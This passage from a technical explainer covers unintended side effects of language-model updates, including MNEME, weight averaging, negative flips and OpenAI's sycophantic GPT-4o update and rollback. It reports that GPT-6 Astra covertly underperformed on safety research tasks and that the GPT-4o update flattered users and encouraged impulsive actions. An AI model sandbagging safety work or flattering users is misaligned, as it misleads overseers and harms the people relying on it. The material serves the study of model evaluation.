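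3. The program compares how strongly each feature contributes to the two models, which shows whether the update amplified it, weakened it or left it alone.
4. A language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a description, which the program reduces to a subject such as "religion".

The researchers used RMU to remove weapons knowledge from three models, until the models scored about 30% on WMDP, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then compared the subjects MNEME identified with the subjects in which the models had become worse on MMLU, a broad exam. MNEME's accuracy was 96%, 98% and 92%, compared with 47% for random choices. The three results average about 95%, as reported in the paper's abstract.

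The researchers also tried MNEME on other updates and compared it with GPT-4o, which predicted the side effects from general knowledge about the kind of training.

| Update and what the method had to find | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: exam subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Insecure code: harmful behavior | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience: harmful behavior | 82.2% | 37.1% |
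| Ordinary instruction data: harmful behavior | 92.9% | 94.1% |

MNEME clearly improves on guessing when the damage is surprising, but guessing worked just as well for ordinary instruction data. Accuracy also doesn't show how much of the damage MNEME missed. In the first row, its recall was 63%, so it failed to find more than a third of the subjects that had become worse. A developer could use it to decide what to test next, but not to certify that an update did no harm.

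MNEME may also miss changes to rare or specialized abilities, because the general text may contain few examples of them. Nor does the method distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. It detects a weakened feature for growing dangerous viruses in the same way as a weakened feature for organic chemistry, so the developer still has to decide which of them the model was supposed to lose.

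## Undoing and compensating for damage in model updates

A developer who finds that an update has damaged a model can undo some or all of the update, or release it anyway because the gains outweigh the losses. Similarly, an agent can put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt (offsetting), or save one vase while breaking another so that a total looks unchanged (compensation).

### Offsetting needs more than one stage

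The agent at the conveyor belt gained by putting the vase back because its score was a sum over time, so it kept the 50 points it had already earned. In most training runs, the developer keeps only the final weights, so only the task loss plus the penalty at the end of training matters. A network that learns the task by step 1,000 and loses it by step 2,000 gets no credit for step 1,000. So, as with model editing, it can't collect a reward first and undo the work later. This is an inference from the form of the penalty, and the comparisons with agents below are also inferences.

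Training in stages makes offsetting possible, as with the model that learned to cite its sources and then lost the habit while learning to be polite. If the developer approved the first stage and never repeated that stage's tests, the approval plays the same role as the agent's 50 points. Offsetting occurs only if the second stage no longer rewards the earlier change, its penalty covers the affected behavior, and its reference model is older than the change.

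The length of the second stage determines how much of the change disappears. If the penalty shrinks the change by 0.1% at each step and nothing opposes the penalty, 37% remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

An agent puts the vase back because doing so is part of its best plan. In training, gradient descent in the first stage does not depend on what the second stage will do, so offsetting is an oversight by the developer. The developer can catch it by repeating every stage's tests at the end of training.

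### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers also offset on purpose. The simplest method takes two saved models and averages them weight by weight:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. The method needs no further training, so a developer can try ten values of α just by testing ten models.

One might expect the halfway point to lose half of the improvement and repair half of the damage, but it can do better. Suppose training moves a single weight from 0 to 1, the loss on the new task is ½(θ − 1)², and the damage to the old task is ½θ². At 0.5, the new task's loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, and the damage is 0.125 instead of 0.5. The average therefore keeps 75% of the improvement and removes 75% of the damage. (In this example, an L2-SP penalty with λ at 1 leads to the same weight, but the developer would have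 to retrain the model to try another λ.)

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced this use of averaging, which they called WiSE-FT, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They started from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can classify photographs without training on the categories. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, then tested it on five related sets that include sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with α = 0.5 for the average.

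| Test images | Original model | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| The five related sets, on average | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |
| The set with the largest loss | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the model on ImageNet and made it worse on the related datasets. The averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model in all three rows. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing distance from the original weights during training, but no penalty strength did as well as averaging. Their explanation for why averaging works is that the original and fine-tuned models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better.

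The damage was hard to detect from ImageNet scores. Models trained with two different learning rates scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but differed by up to 8 points on the related images. ImageNet score alone would therefore have given a developer almost no basis for choosing the model with less collateral change.

Averaging the old and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and apparently stays in a region where intermediate weights also perform well. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that does no better than chance. The experiments cover only image classification, which is far simpler than what people ask of a language model.

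### The alignment tax

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried averaging on language models. They trained a 3-billion-weight model to give answers that people would rate as helpful and harmless. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, a loss called the alignment tax. They then compared averaging with stopping training early, penalizing changes to weights or outputs, and training only a small set of added weights.

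Every method reduced both the tax and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. In a separate test with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, it did much better than a KL penalty at three different weights. It also beat mixing old training text into the new data on two of three kinds of benchmark, even with four times as much old text as new. That old text was only about 0.03% of the model's original training data, so it probably left out many of the skills that needed protection.

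Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, this would keep only a fifth of the change that training made. It would be surprising if discarding the rest didn't hurt alignment, so they may have meant the ratio the other way round.

They also found that averaging affects some parts of the network differently from others. Averaging only the first 8 of 26 layers improved both the reward and the language scores, perhaps because those layers represent words in ways that every task uses. They therefore developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model, it raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, but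 none of the measured scores fell.

### What averaging gives up

Averaging the old and new models does not distinguish the changes the developer wanted from the side effects. Suppose an update has to replace the answer "Swedish" with "Chilean". The score for "Chilean" minus the score for "Swedish" is −3 in the old model and +2 in the new one. If the difference changes evenly between the two, it is −0.5 at the halfway point, and the averaged model outputs "Swedish" again. To keep the new answer, the developer would need to give the new model a weight α above 0.6. Changes that the new model made by a narrow margin are the first to disappear.

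Averaging the old and new models' weights can also bring back the old model's faults. If the update taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer who averages to recover its translation skills may also recover some of its earlier willingness to comply. Lindner and colleagues wanted agents to undo the changes they made in order to complete a task but keep the task's results. Averaging can't separate the changes to undo from those to keep, except crudely, by using different ratios for different layers.

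Sometimes a developer wants to recover part of a model's earlier state before further training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses WiSE-FT to average the weights of two checkpoints from the same supervised fine-tuning run. The later checkpoint is more likely to be right on its first attempt, while the earlier one produces more varied attempts. The averaged model largely combined these strengths. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model then reached a higher first-attempt score, with less data, than starting from either checkpoint.

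Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, makes such steps back part of reinforcement learning. During training, the developer keeps a running average of the model's recent weights. At intervals, the developer resets the model to that average and the average to the initial model. The model recovers quickly after each reset, and in tests by the method's developers it ended with more reward and less drift after the same number of training steps. The largest test used a model with 7 billion weights that answered technical questions. ProRL, by contrast, moves the reference forward to the model.

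None of this works if the two models' weights differ too much. Harmon and colleagues averaged several pairs of public models and compared the results with the size of the change from training, relative to the size of the starting weights.

| Trained model | Size of the change | Result of averaging with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 1.8% | Slight overall improvement |
| OpenThinker3 | Just above 20% | Large losses, endlessly repeated words |
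| Qwen2.5-Coder | 87% | Moderate to large losses |

The averaged OpenThinker3 often failed to reach an answer. The halfway point was good in the one-weight example because both losses were simple bowls, but a real network's losses evidently don't keep that shape over a long distance. Three pairs are too few to show how large a change can be before averaging fails, but a developer can measure the change before trying to average. The size of the change also explains some of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, whose models had probably moved much less.

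### From 80 to 82

Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and its successor answers 82. The new model looks slightly better. A comparison of the individual answers might give this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Old model wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Suppose an updated model gets ten questions right that the old model got wrong, and eight wrong that the old model got right. If the ten are about films and the eight are about drug interactions, a pharmacist who relied on the old model has good reason to object. A penalty for a drop in the total number of correct answers would be zero, because the total rose by two. A penalty for any change would count all 18, including the ten improvements. A penalty for losses alone would count only the eight new errors, called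 negative flips, much as relative reachability counts only the states an agent can no longer reach.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap.

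### Counting flips and correcting for luck

Harmon and colleagues applied this kind of count to their nearly 30 pairs of models. They argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so a benchmark shouldn't treat its questions as interchangeable.

Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. If a question has *k* options, a model that guesses is wrong *k* − 1 times for each time it is right. A model with accuracy *a* therefore gets about (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. The researchers estimate the share of losses due to chance as

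(1 − a_old)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_new)

and subtract it from the losses they counted. With four options, the example gives 0.2/3 × 0.18, or 1.2%, so the corrected loss is 6.8% instead of 8%. The correction for gains is the same size, which leaves a gain of 8.8%.

The formula assumes that guessing an answer correctly before training is unrelated to getting it wrong afterwards. This seems unlikely, because a model that didn't know an answer before training often still won't know it. A model with 80% accuracy that learns and forgets nothing but guesses afresh each time would be guessing on about 27% of the questions, and 5% of all its answers would flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so the model would appear to have forgotten 3.7%.

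The error is probably smaller than this, because models tend to repeat their wrong answers. INTELLECT-2, which the researchers suspect hardly differs from its starting model, had a measured loss of only 1.3%. The researchers also found the same overall pattern when they counted only the questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. Large losses are therefore credible, but a loss of two or three percent may be mostly noise.

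| Trained model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 14 billion weights | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| QwQ, 32 billion, trained to reason | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion, trained to reason | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron, 7 billion, trained to reason about code | 17.7% | 6.7% |

In the first two rows, gains and losses nearly cancel, so an ordinary average would show little change. For the Qwen model, gains in mathematics compensated for losses in general knowledge. It lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% in general knowledge, but lost 6.2% and gained 17.8% in mathematics. The update would therefore hurt someone who uses the model for facts and help someone who uses it for mathematics.

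The breadth of the training data seemed to matter more than the method. Models trained only on code or mathematics usually lost more than models trained on a mixture. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference. This conflicts with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, but it is weak evidence against them because these public models also differ in their data and starting points.

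A model can appear to have lost an answer it still knows. Coding models sometimes put the right answer inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find it. When another language model read the answers, the worst outlier improved but the overall trends stayed the same. Such a failure is still a loss for a user who needs the answer in a particular format.

### Training against negative flips

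Harmon and colleagues suggest that developers could penalize negative flips directly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues had already tried something close to this in image research, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Their method, focal distillation, trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old model's and gives more weight to examples that the old model classified correctly.

If the weight is 5 for examples the old model got right and 1 for the rest, the same departure from the old model adds five times as much to the loss on an example it got right as on one it got wrong. The new model is therefore freer to correct old mistakes than under an ordinary KL penalty, which would hold it to right and wrong answers alike. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) notes that the method produces fewer negative flips than ordinary distillation when developers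 change the architecture of an image classifier.

Focal distillation still penalizes some improvements as well as losses. It discourages the new model from becoming more confident in a correct answer and, if the weight on old mistakes is above zero, from correcting some of those mistakes. A developer could instead penalize only a fall in the probability of the correct answer, the equivalent of max(*d*, 0) for agents. Both approaches need an answer key, which is easy to provide for photographs of dogs but hard for advice about a family quarrel.

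Some negative flips come from the randomness of training. Two new models trained in the same way will get different questions wrong that the old model got right, so combining them avoids some of these errors. Yan and colleagues found that using several networks together as the reference model reduced negative flips further without affecting accuracy. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* averages the weights of several new models into one. This reduced negative flips as much as combining the models' predictions did, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

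Averaging requires models with matching weights, but a company that replaces its language model often changes the architecture too. *MUSCLE* (2024), from researchers at Apple, instead leaves the new model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the model compatible with its predecessor on one task. This reduced negative flips, the cases where an update makes an answer worse, by 40% on multiple-choice tests and by 27% on summarization.

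A text has no single correct summary, so the researchers extended the idea of a flip to cases where the new model's summary is worse than the old one's. They also looked at inconsistent changes more generally. These can matter even when both answers are wrong, because someone who has learned to recognize a model's usual mistake has to learn to recognize the new one.

Penalizing only losses can leave harmful additions unpenalized, because an update can add knowledge of how to make a weapon, or a habit of flattery, without making any earlier answer wrong. Attainable utility preservation avoids this weakness by counting gains too.

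### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reported that the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

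The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including more recent data and better use of feedback and ChatGPT's memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A high user rating can compensate for a low score on the main reward signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1 (these numbers are invented). With 90% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.95 to 0.64. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75, even if no one meant to reward flattery.

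OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior.
- **Trials with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** had the model in their hands, and some said that its behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

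None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable test results against the vague unease of a few testers. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Counting negative flips would not have helped much, because the count covers only the questions in the test and flattery needn't change any factual answer. The user trials were a poor check because they measured approval, which the model was wrongly seeking. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on somebody having thought of sycophancy in advance. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the measurements looked good.

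On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

A rollback sets α to 0 in the averaging formula, which removes all of the damage and every improvement in the update. For the model itself, this is a better repair than almost anything an agent can do, because the restored weights are identical to the old ones, while a glued vase is still broken. But the rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. As with Li's refunded double charge, the developer should record the harm as well as the repair.

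### Users who want the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described its removal as the loss of a friend or companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that is a lot of people on a service of that size.

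GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most standard tests, so comparing scores did little to predict the protest. Users were comparing the new model with the one they had talked to the day before. Naiff and Goel point out that when an agent undoes an old change, it can harm people who have come to rely on that change. The same applies to replacing a model or rolling one back. The April rollback came after three days, when few people could have grown attached to the new version, but many more could have after a year.

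The previous release is therefore a separate reference from the original checkpoint and from the model that a training run started with. A developer who compares a new model only with an internal checkpoint may miss changes that matter to users, because users never saw that checkpoint. Negative flips are most informative when the developer counts them against the version people are using.

The developer still doesn't have to preserve everything people have grown used to. Users also rated the sycophantic update well, and some who missed GPT-4o may have partly missed its tendency to agree with them. Their reliance is a reason to change the model carefully and with notice, but it is weaker evidence that the old behavior was good for them.

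Unlike an agent in a room, a developer can also keep both states by running the old and new models side by side while people test their work on the new one and move to it. This takes extra computing power and leaves the old model's faults in use for longer.
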